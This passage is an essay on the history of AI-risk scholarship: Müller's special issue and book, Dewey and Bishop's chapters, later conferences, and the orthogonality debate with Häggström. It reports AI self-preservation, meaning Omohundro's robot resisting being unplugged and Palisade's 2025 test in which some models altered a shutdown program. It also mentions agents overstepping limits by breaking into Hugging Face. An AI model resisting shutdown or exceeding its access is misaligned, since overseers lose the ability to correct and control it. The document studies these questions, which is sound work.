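Müller also asked whether an agent can have real goals without being able to feel pain and pleasure. If it cannot, he wrote, then an agent with goals is also a moral patient, a being that we have to treat ethically.

The idea that wanting requires feeling has some merit. If you want something, it seems to matter to you whether you get it, and it is hard to see how anything could matter to a being that feels nothing. But a company can aim for a larger market share without feeling anything. A defender of the idea would answer that companies get their aims from the people who run them. The same might be true of a machine, which would then have only its designers' goals.

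If real goals require experience, designers who gave a machine real goals would also have made a being that they might wrong by boxing it or switching it off. Kornai's use of Gewirth's argument would then cover less than he hoped, because the argument starts from an agent with purposes and would not apply to an unfeeling machine that behaved as if it had them. Such a machine could be just as dangerous as one that felt.

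People will not be able to tell from behaviour alone which kind of machine they have built, so Müller's moral conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that a particular machine feels something. He kept the question in the 2016 version of the editorial but dropped the sentence about moral patients.

### "Theological speculation"

Müller doubted that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, so he thought that calling a machine "intelligent" conveys little about it. He quoted Yudkowsky's advice to "resist the temptation to spread quantifiers over all possible minds", and added that the set of possible intelligent systems is even larger than the set of possible minds.

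This advice has little effect on the orthogonality thesis but creates a problem for instrumental convergence. Orthogonality requires only that one machine be possible for each combination of intelligence and goal. Convergence is about what most goals have in common, and "most" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to count. Suppose there are ten possible goals, nine that reach far into the future and one that ends with the present task. If builders pick goals at random, nine machines in ten have a reason to protect themselves, but hardly any do if customers nearly always buy machines with the tenth goal.

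He also feared that a machine far more intelligent than people must remain unfathomable and uncontrollable, though he wrote that this "needs clarification". People can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, but she can foresee that she will lose because she knows the program is built to win. People might not know the goal of an unknown mind. The beginner's prediction also does not help her win, so this kind of knowledge supports warnings about superintelligence better than it supports plans to control it.

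With so many obstacles, Müller thought the work was in danger of looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot had asked whether hopes of living on as software were science or faith, and Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues had called belief in the singularity "fideistic", or based on faith. An author can avoid Bringsjord's charge by making only conditional claims, such as what a superintelligence would do if somebody built one. Müller's worry still applies to those claims, because they are about a kind of thing that nobody has observed.

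Such claims differ from theology only if something could show them to be wrong. Omohundro's reasoning also applies to machines much weaker than a superintelligence. If it is right, programs with a task and the freedom to act should sometimes take resources that nobody gave them. Researchers could not test this properly in 2014 but can now, although tests on existing systems provide only indirect evidence about far more capable ones.

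Müller concluded in 2014 that "cautious progress is better than nothing". In the 2016 version he wrote instead that it is better than "rushing headlong into the dark", which is an easier standard to meet.

### Readers, and a book

In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016), the special issue's editor, reported about 20,000 downloads of the issue from the journal's own site in the first year, and wrote that three of the journal's five most downloaded papers came from it. He did not break the downloads down by paper, but they average about 2,000 for each of the ten items, including the editorial. PT-AI's figures give a lower average for the proceedings of the 2013 conference, about 1,200 a chapter, though the two counts may not use the same method.

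Downloads do not show agreement, since critics have to download a paper to attack it, and many people never read the papers they download. Some readers probably came to the issue because of the publicity around that time. The papers went online in April and May 2014, close to the newspaper warning by Hawking, Russell and two colleagues, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer.

By January 2015, according to Müller, the current and past presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had written that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science fact. But in the same statement they urged colleagues to help identify and study the risks.

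The publishers suggested turning the issue into a book with some recent material. CRC Press published *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* at the end of 2015, with 2016 as its official date. It contains the nine papers, a revised editorial and two new chapters, by Daniel Dewey of FHI and Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London. The new chapters take up 38 of about 280 pages. The title no longer includes "impacts" or "general", and dropping "general" suits Bishop's chapter, much of which is about machines that already exist.

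### Dewey on ending the period of risk

Most authors in the special issue asked how to make one machine safe, but Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, asked how to deal with the risk from all the others. A fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion so quick that people have little time to respond. Dewey argued that if every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic takeoff, humanity's chances of survival fall exponentially until something ends the period of risk. With a risk of *p* per project, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 200 and there are ten projects a year, the chance is 61 per cent after ten years and 8 per cent after fifty.

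The formula gives every project the same risk. If the first project instead had a 5 per cent risk and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the risks would add up to no more than 10 per cent, and humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all of them, however many there were. So Dewey's conclusion requires that the risk does not shrink quickly, perhaps because new and careless projects keep starting. It also requires that fast takeoffs are possible. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are impossible should never put the chance of surviving this danger below 50 per cent.

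The slides of Dewey's talk *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014) describe how the accident might happen. Somebody mistakenly misuses a system with very powerful abilities to infer and plan. The system seeks resources and its own preservation, as instrumental convergence predicts, and does worldwide damage as a side effect, by spreading infrastructure or by neutralising whatever threatens it. Dewey thought any one use might go well, but an accident was likely over many uses.

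Dewey's chapter sets three conditions for a strategy to end this risk. It must still work if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects. It must allow for the difficulty of controlling a powerful AI on top of the difficulty of building one. Finally, it must work even though many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution.

The condition about governments now matters in practice. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Anthropic gave its model Mythos to selected companies and organisations instead of releasing it to the public, and offered to help the US government defend against the risks of such models.

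Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, illustrate the condition about careless projects with examples from the history of nuclear weapons. Scientists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later programmes took less care. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives meant for their first bomb while assembling it. These few cases cannot establish a trend, but they show that a careful first project does not remove the danger from later ones.

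Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk.

| Strategy | How it could work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Governments agree on limits and enforce them everywhere | Turchin and colleagues thought that enforcement would need something close to a world government, which few would support without a spectacular accident |
| Sovereign AI | A superintelligence acts by itself on a global scale and prevents catastrophes | If its goals are wrong, nobody may be able to correct them |
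| AI-empowered project | People keep control of a powerful AI and use it to stop dangerous projects | They gain enormous power, and rivals who expect this have a reason to race or attack |
| Another decisive technological advantage | Some other technology lets one group stop all the rest | The same concentration of power, and a technology that nobody may have in time |

Three of the four end with one machine or one group stronger than everyone else. Turchin and colleagues objected that the hope of using a first AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarise AI. States might also hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which would give nobody a decisive advantage. This could delay dangerous projects, but it would not end the period of risk as long as it depended on threats.

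In the slides, Dewey had thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan and carry out, because people knew too little. He preferred to gradually improve future people's knowledge of the risks, ability to coordinate and safety techniques. His example was climate science, in which part-time academic work had mattered early on and simple models had remained useful. He noted that gradual improvement of this kind may take tens to hundreds of years. If AI arrives within a few decades, as most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll expected, the work may not be finished in time.

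How much of this matters depends on the speed of a takeoff. In a slow one, people would see smaller accidents first and could respond, and no single project would easily pull far ahead. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10 per cent chance that this would take under three months, 25 per cent under a year and 50 per cent under three years. He called the figures "not robust". On these numbers, a takeoff fast enough to worry Dewey is less likely than not but far from negligible. People still argue about takeoff speed. One reader of *The Problem*, a 2025 case for not building superintelligence yet, objected that its reasoning relied on very fast takeoff.

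### Bishop on what computers lack

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop answered Hawking's warning, made in a December 2014 television interview, that AI would redesign itself and supersede humanity. Bishop had chaired AISB, the British AI society, until that year. He gave three arguments that computers will never match the whole of the human mind.

In his argument about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies", Bishop tried to show that the idea of a conscious program leads to absurdity. A program running on a fixed input goes through a definite series of states, such as A, B, C and D. A rock's atoms move constantly, so over four moments it passes through four different physical states, which we can also label A, B, C and D. If going through the series is enough to make a computer feel pain, then the rock feels pain, and so does a cup of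 tea. Under other labellings, they also have every other experience a program could have. Bishop concluded that anyone who rejects this has to reject the idea that a program can be conscious.

Chalmers is among the critics he names. The usual objection is that a program follows rules, so different input would have led it through different states, whereas the rock would not have followed those rules. A defender of Bishop can ask why states that a machine never enters should affect what it feels.

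Bishop applied Searle's Chinese room argument about understanding to neural networks. In 2012 a Google network learned to pick out cats by training on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. Searle could do the network's calculations by hand without recognising a cat. Bishop also cited a finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool another network trained on different images. This shows that networks sort images by features that people don't use. But it is a fault in performance, which engineers can measure and reduce, while Searle's argument would apply equally to a network that never made a mistake.

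The third argument, from the physicist Roger Penrose, is about mathematical insight. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement *G* that *F* cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that *G* is true, so her mind does more than *F* does. The weak point is that she can show only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that too. To know that *G* is true, she has to know that *F* is consistent, and she might have no way of knowing this if *F* were as complicated as her own reasoning. Bishop acknowledged that critics had attacked such arguments "extensively and vociferously" and left the details aside.

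Of the three arguments, only Penrose's would limit what a machine can do, rather than what it feels or understands. Yet Bishop concluded from all three that a human working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. Chess is a counterexample, because the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. Language models also solve research problems in mathematics, the field where Penrose thought humans had the advantage. Penrose was writing about what machines can do in principle, so this does not refute him, but it makes his argument a poor basis for feeling safe.

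Bishop also argued that a robot's goals only reflect its designer's wishes, and asked why a robot would set out to subjugate mankind unless somebody had programmed it to. Omohundro's chess robot, in the same book, is a counterexample, because it would resist its owner even though nobody had told it to. Bishop cites neither Omohundro nor Bostrom.

### Artificial stupidity

Bishop's positive case, which concerns machines that are not clever enough, is stronger. As a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he doubted that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war, which require a soldier to tell combatants from civilians, respond in proportion and judge whether force is necessary. He took an example from a Human Rights Watch report, in which a frightened mother runs towards her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably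 understand the scene, but a machine might detect one person running and two with weapons.

Bishop feared escalation more than single mistakes. In 2011 two pricing programs that sellers used on Amazon raised the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93. Simple rules can cause this. If one program always charges 27 per cent more than its rival and the rival always matches it, a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 52 rounds. By then South Korea had put machine-gun robots, remotely controlled by human operators, on its border with North Korea. Bishop imagined similar robots on the other side and a minor incursion that ended in nuclear war.

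This case supports Müller's remark, which the other authors hardly took up, that a system can be dangerous without being an agent. Neither pricing program was intelligent or planned to raise the price to millions. The damage came from how their rules interacted.

Bishop denied that machines would become superintelligent, but wrote that current AI systems already pose "a real 'existential threat' to humanity" because of their stupidity. The publisher's description of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* wrongly credits him with showing that "there is no need to worry", and Müller wrongly summarised him as finding no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI.

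### "Normal ethics" and "existential risks"

Müller saw in the two new chapters a divide opening in the debate between "normal ethics", which deals with the challenges for AI and with known dangers such as its military use, and "existential risks", which deals with the challenges for humanity as a whole. He complained that people on the existential-risk side ignored the traditional problems of the philosophy of AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote, discusses consciousness and mental content only in a footnote and does not mention embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body.

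Müller thought it was a mistake either to stick to the traditional problems or to ignore them. He agreed with Dreyfus that the history of AI is full of first-step fallacies, and with Bostrom that past failed predictions do not show that AI is impossible. Both sides might be wrong, he argued, so "we need to talk," and people should look into the consequences of superintelligence while taking the arguments against it into account.

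Some arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose Bishop persuades a reader that there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence is impossible, and the reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if Bishop is wrong. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 per cent, the figure at which Müller would get off the plane. A person can think that Bishop is probably right and still want somebody to do Dewey's work. Bostrom can defend the footnote by saying that his argument is about what machines do, whether or not they are conscious.

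The divide conflates two disagreements, one over whether machines can become superintelligent and one over which harms deserve attention, so several of Müller's contributors do not fit clearly on either side. Bishop rejected superintelligence but still feared an existential catastrophe. Sandberg worked for FHI, but he wrote for the same book about whether an emulated mouse can suffer, which is one of the traditional problems. Brundage reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), and his own chapter covers ordinary moral rules as well as superintelligence.

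### Whether it was the first

Müller opened the 2016 editorial by calling the book "the first edited volume on the risks of AI", but *Singularity Hypotheses* had come out almost three years earlier. One of its four parts, "Concerns about artificial superintelligence", has five chapters, including Omohundro on rationally shaped AI, Yudkowsky on friendly AI, and Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm on machine ethics. Another part contains Itamar Arel's chapter on the threat from an AGI that pursues rewards. Müller cited *Singularity Hypotheses* in both editorials.

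His claim is true only in a narrow sense. Most of the 20 chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* are about whether a singularity will happen or what it would be, so Müller's was probably the first collection entirely about the risks of AI. The publisher has since softened "the first volume" in the original description to "one of the first books" in the blurb of the 2020 paperback, Müller (2020).

The older book also did more to get the two sides to respond to each other. Its editors gave a whole part to sceptics and printed a short response after most chapters, often by an opponent. Kurzweil replied to Theodore Modis, who had argued that the singularity cannot happen, and Vinge replied to Bringsjord. In 2014 Müller cited these responses as an example of vitriolic exchanges in a respectable publication. Müller's own book ends with Bishop's chapter, which has no reply.

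## What became of the shared venue after 2016

Müller ended the 2016 book by urging philosophers of AI and people worried about existential risk to talk to each other. He kept the PT-AI conferences going, but they dealt less and less with superintelligence. AGI-Impacts does not appear to have had a second meeting. Philosophers and AI researchers kept discussing the risks of general AI together, but mostly at events that other people organised, which had far more money and better-known participants.

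### From Leeds to Amsterdam

The third PT-AI conference met in Leeds on 4 and 5 November 2017. PT-AI's *General Information* (2017) lists "Superintelligence & singularity" and "Risk to humanity & AI safety" among the conference's themes. Müller (2018) reported in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017* that the organisers received 77 submissions and accepted 36 per cent after double-blind review. Only one of the 32 papers in that volume has "superintelligent" in its title. In it, Michael Prinzing proposed instructing a superintelligence to love humanity, but a programmer would find love no easier to define than human welfare. Sander Beckers argued in the same volume that anyone who takes the possible suffering of people and machines seriously should call for a ban on conscious AI.

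Müller noticed more work on ethics and machine learning than before, and a stronger "feel" that the field had entered the mainstream. He was looking forward to a 2019 conference, but the next one took place in September 2021, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and online. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, opened it with a talk on AI and truth-telling, according to PT-AI's *Conference Programme* (2021).

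For the fifth conference, in Erlangen in December 2023, the organisers shortened the name to "Philosophy of AI" (PhAI) and founded a society to run the series. They accepted 18 per cent of 181 submissions, according to the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)* (2023). That spring, prominent AI researchers had signed public letters about the danger of extinction, which newspapers covered widely. Yet none of the 29 talks on the programme published by PT-AI has existential risk in its title. One of the 19 posters does, and in it Kanyu Wang argued that now was "not the right time" to prioritise the subject.

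PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), for the October conference in Amsterdam, contains 28 abstracts and the titles of 23 posters. Many of them are about what language models mean, know or believe, and no talk was on superintelligence or existential risk. Rayane El Masri and Aaron Snoswell wanted developers to use the ethics of care when training language models to follow human values. Kris Goffin's talk came closest to Omohundro's concerns. Goffin argued that reinforcement learning could give a machine "proto-fear", a state that detects danger and prompts a response to it, without any conscious experience. Such a machine would learn something like a drive for self-preservation from rewards, whereas Omohundro's chess robot works out that it should protect itself.

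The series had never had many talks on superintelligence. There were five on it and related subjects in 2011 and one in 2013, shortly after AGI-Impacts had given specialists in the subject their own conference. The later numbers do not show whether specialists stopped submitting papers or referees rejected them. Hostility among the organisers is an unlikely reason, since the 2023 programme committee included Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written a book on existential risk, and Elliott Thornley, who wrote *The shutdown problem*.

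The subject did come up in other venues that Müller was involved in. At a workshop at his research centre in Erlangen in November 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai spoke on AI safety research and catastrophic risks, according to PAIR (2025). He also co-edits *Philosophy of AI*, the journal that now takes the conference papers. It has printed a debate about an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. On this argument, humanity survives only if technical obstacles or a ban keep AI from becoming so powerful, or if people give AI harmless goals or detect and disable any system with harmful ones.

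If each of their four routes to survival has a 50 per cent chance of failing, regardless of whether the others fail, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, it is about 66 per cent. Breaking the total down this way makes disagreements about it easier to settle, because people can say which route they have more faith in, but they still have to estimate the four probabilities themselves.

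### The AGI conferences

FHI had expected to hold its Winter Intelligence Conference every two years, but the one in 2012 seems to have been the last. The AGI community kept meeting annually without FHI. *Impressions and Links from MlPrague 2023 & AGI 2023* (Laub, 2023) describes its June 2023 conference in Stockholm. Safety papers became part of the ordinary proceedings. For example, Everitt and Hutter presented their design for an agent that treats rewards as evidence about its goal at the 2016 AGI conference.

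This arrangement has an advantage over a separate conference, because the same reviewers assess the work of people who build systems and people who analyse the systems' goals. But an AGI conference draws few philosophers, and by 2016 the researchers with the largest computers were mostly outside the AGI community, where FHI had a better way to reach them.

### Puerto Rico, New Orleans and *Philosophical Studies*

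In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the year before, invited several dozen people to a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Bostrom, Armstrong, Sandberg, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dewey and Hibbard, all from the circle around AGI-Impacts, met Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, who soon co-founded OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. The special issue had no authors from that side of the field.

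The participants produced an open letter and a list of research priorities instead of a volume of papers. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the list. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research. That summer the institute divided about $7 million of it among 37 projects, which reviewers had chosen from nearly 300 applications. In 2012 the only money on offer had been a prize of $1000. The organisers of AGI-Impacts had hoped that refereed publication would bring benefits such as respectability and the attention of leading researchers. A closed meeting with a rich donor brought most of these more quickly, but outsiders could not read and criticise what people said there.

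The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics and Society, which first met in New Orleans in 2018, is closer to the original model. Two large computer science associations run it, referees choose the papers, and the proceedings are public. The Future of Humanity Institute's publication list includes several papers from it. In one, Ryan Carey examined a machine that is unsure exactly what people want and so treats an order to shut down as useful information. He showed that the machine may ignore the order if its designers made a mistake in its model of people. Most papers at the conference are about other subjects, such as bias, privacy and regulation, so the subject of AGI-Impacts became a small part of a much larger field.

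The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, gave philosophers a venue of their own. It paid a group of them to work on AI safety for part of 2023. According to CAIS, they organised workshops, including one with $50,000 of funding that brought together technical and conceptual researchers, and created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. The guest speakers included Müller, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and several philosophers known for work outside AI, such as Shelly Kagan and L. A. Paul.

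| Venue | Who took part | How papers were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-Impacts, 2012 | Mostly people trying to build AGI, with staff of FHI and the Singularity Institute | Double-blind review of abstracts, then review of full papers by the editor | Nine papers in a journal of AI |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Invited heads of AI companies, professors, staff of the risk institutes | No papers | An open letter, research priorities and grants |
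| AI, Ethics and Society, from 2018 | Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists | Refereed submissions | Proceedings of each conference |
| *Philosophical Studies* issue | Mainly professional philosophers, some with grants from CAIS | By a refereed philosophy journal | Papers alongside other work in philosophy |

No later venue combined everything FHI had tried to bring together in 2012. The Puerto Rico meeting included people who build AI, and the *Philosophical Studies* issue had the philosophers who were scarce in Müller's special issue. As with Müller's issue, an organisation already convinced of the danger paid many of the people involved. But *Philosophical Studies* is a leading general philosophy journal whose readers have no particular interest in AI, so publication there is better evidence that the arguments interest philosophers than publication in a specialist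 journal would be.

### Later work on the papers' arguments

The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published another paper on the subject in 2017, a model of how a self-improving machine might cause a catastrophe. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace an accident back to the events that must coincide to cause it. Its sources include the special issue papers by Omohundro and Brundage.

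In a simplified tree, a catastrophe requires that a machine becomes superintelligent, that its goals are unsafe and that people fail to contain it. If each has a probability of one half once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is one in eight. A safeguard that halves the chance of failed containment also halves the chance of catastrophe. The method goes some way towards the rigour that the 2012 call had asked for, because a critic can point to a missing branch. The probabilities remain guesses, so the tree is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating the danger.

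Omohundro's example of a robot with a reason to stop its roboticist from pulling the plug also became a technical problem, which Armstrong worked on with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) starts with a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches it off and brings it inside, so it loses reward. A robot that learns by SARSA, the method Potapov and Rodionov used, updates its estimates from what it actually does next, including the interruptions, so it may learn to avoid going out. Q-learning, another standard method, updates from the best available next action, so interruptions do not distort what it learns as long as it keeps exploring. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to change SARSA to get the same result.

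The proof covers what a machine learns from temporary interruptions. A machine that plans far ahead and expects to be switched off for good is a harder case. Still, the problem in Omohundro's example had become the subject of a theorem about algorithms that engineers use. One author came from FHI and one from a leading company, the kind of collaboration that AGI-Impacts was meant to encourage.

In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. It gave them a series of simple mathematics problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, altered the shutdown program and carried on. This outwardly matched Omohundro's reasoning, since a model that is off cannot finish the problems. But the models had also been told to solve the problems, and researchers at Google DeepMind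 found that the models they tested complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The behaviour therefore looks more like a mistake about which instruction came first than a wish to survive, though people still need to fix it before they rely on an off switch.

Kornai continued to use Gewirth's principle in his lecture of the same year. Björn Lundgren, a philosopher who has worked with Müller on the conferences, published "No value alignment without control" in 2026, according to PAIR.

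### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller became more critical of the argument for existential risk after his years at FHI. In 2014 he had suggested that a superintelligence might not be an agent with goals. In 2021 he and Michael Cannon, his doctoral student at Eindhoven, argued instead that a machine intelligent enough to escape human control would also be able to think about whether its goals were good.

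Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accepted both only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

| Sense of "intelligence" | "A superintelligence would be out of human control" | "Any level of intelligence can go with any goal" |
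|---|---|---|
| General: what humans have, but much more of it | True | Doubtful, because people with general intelligence reflect on their goals and revise them |
| Instrumental: skill at finding means to a given goal | Doubtful, because a machine that stays within its task is no threat | True |

The conclusion does not follow if the sense changes between the premises, and one premise loses its support if the sense stays the same. The dispute is about the two cells marked doubtful in the table.

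For the instrumental row, Müller and Cannon used Omohundro's paper from the special issue. Programs already play Go far better than any human and are harmless, whereas Omohundro's chess machine is dangerous because it looks beyond the game. Müller and Cannon compared the two to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They saw no reason why a machine that can widen its view like a general should stop just before it considers its own goals.

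Müller and Cannon illustrated this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear superintelligence expect the program to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". They do not expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon called the line between these two groups of thoughts arbitrary.

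They also considered two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than another, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They objected that people could then call human extinction bad only by their own standards. The second is to say that the machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it. They thought this claim needed its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

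Müller and Cannon were right that the usual presentation relies on two definitions, since Bostrom defined superintelligence by human abilities and intelligence by skill at planning. The argument in the general row is weaker. A machine that reflects on its goals may change them, but not necessarily for the better. People who reflected on their goals have joined murderous movements as well as charities. Müller and Cannon themselves thought there were some arguments that human extinction is ethically best, and that these might persuade a superintelligence. Reflection would make people safe only if it led most machines to goals that protect people, which is a much stronger claim than that machines can reflect.

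The argument for risk also doesn't need the disputed word. Cappelen and his colleagues write about "extremely powerful" AI systems, and power in that sense is the ability to get one's way against people who resist. A machine could have that power whether or not its intelligence was like a human's, and the remaining question is what goals such a machine would have.

Language models have since learned from human writing to discuss promises, suffering and the relative importance of Go as fluently as most people. Müller and Cannon were therefore right to doubt that a machine would have access only to the first group of thoughts on the list. But OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face, so access to moral ideas is not enough to make a machine act on them. These systems are not superintelligent, and one could still argue that a much more capable system would take the ideas more seriously.

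### Häggström's reply

Müller presented the argument in a session on "Risks of AI" at an online conference in July 2021 (CEPE/IACAP, *Conference Program*, 2021). Cannon posted *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* on LessWrong and asked readers there, the people most likely to disagree, whether he and Müller had missed anything. Häggström, who works at Chalmers, wrote the fullest reply. He dated his draft 14 September, two weeks before the PT-AI conference opened there.

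Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argued that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He went through four explanations Müller and Cannon had listed for why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal:

- It cannot reflect on its goals. He rejected this because a superintelligence can do whatever people can.
- It can reflect but does not. He left this open, since the answer may depend on how people design the machine.
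- It reflects but does not revise. He thought this was nearly always right.
- It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones. He rejected this because a machine's goals just are what it acts to achieve.

The third explanation uses the same reasoning as Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill, so a machine that wants paperclips will usually refuse to switch to protecting ecosystems. Häggström gave an exception, in which a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts its goal, and promise a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

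He treated the moral thoughts of AlphaGo+++ in the same way. Making a machine more intelligent does not make it more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false, because the utility is zero if the number of wins stays the same. The machine therefore rejects the sentence even though it understands it.

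The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. He admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have fixed final goals, which is part of what he was defending.

He therefore allowed for one way that Müller and Cannon could be right, which he called the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and people might not be safe even if all three hold. If the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have a reason to rebuild human bodies into something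 that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström finally treats the doubt as a probability. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that it is true and protects everybody. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 0.10, or 7 per cent. Müller and Cannon's objection would make the danger negligible only if it were almost certainly correct, and they did not claim that. They wrote that they might be wrong, that the stakes justified more investigation, and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very great damage.

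Armstrong had commented on drafts of both papers. He suggested to Häggström a position between the two sides, in which machines that revise their goals may each settle on one of several stable goals, rather than all reaching the same goal or each reaching a different one. Designers would then need to find out which starting points lead to good stable goals. This is the most useful idea in the exchange, because experiments on learning systems could help to answer that question. Nobody knows whether results from present systems would hold for more capable ones.

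### The end of FHI

FHI, which had hosted AGI-Impacts, belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to Sandberg's history, the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers had tried in their early years to write papers that other academics would accept. They eventually published hundreds of items on AI, pandemics and ethics, but this record did not protect the institute in a dispute over how a university department should run.

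Several of the people from the 2012 conference had left long before. Ó héigeartaigh moved to Cambridge and helped build up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dewey went to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the largest funders of AI safety. Brundage worked at FHI and then advised OpenAI on policy until 2024. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI. Müller went to Leeds, Eindhoven and then Erlangen, where he is a professor of the philosophy and ethics of AI. After the closure, Bostrom left Oxford and set up a small non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and Sandberg joined the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started as a group within FHI, survived the closure because it had become independent in 2021.
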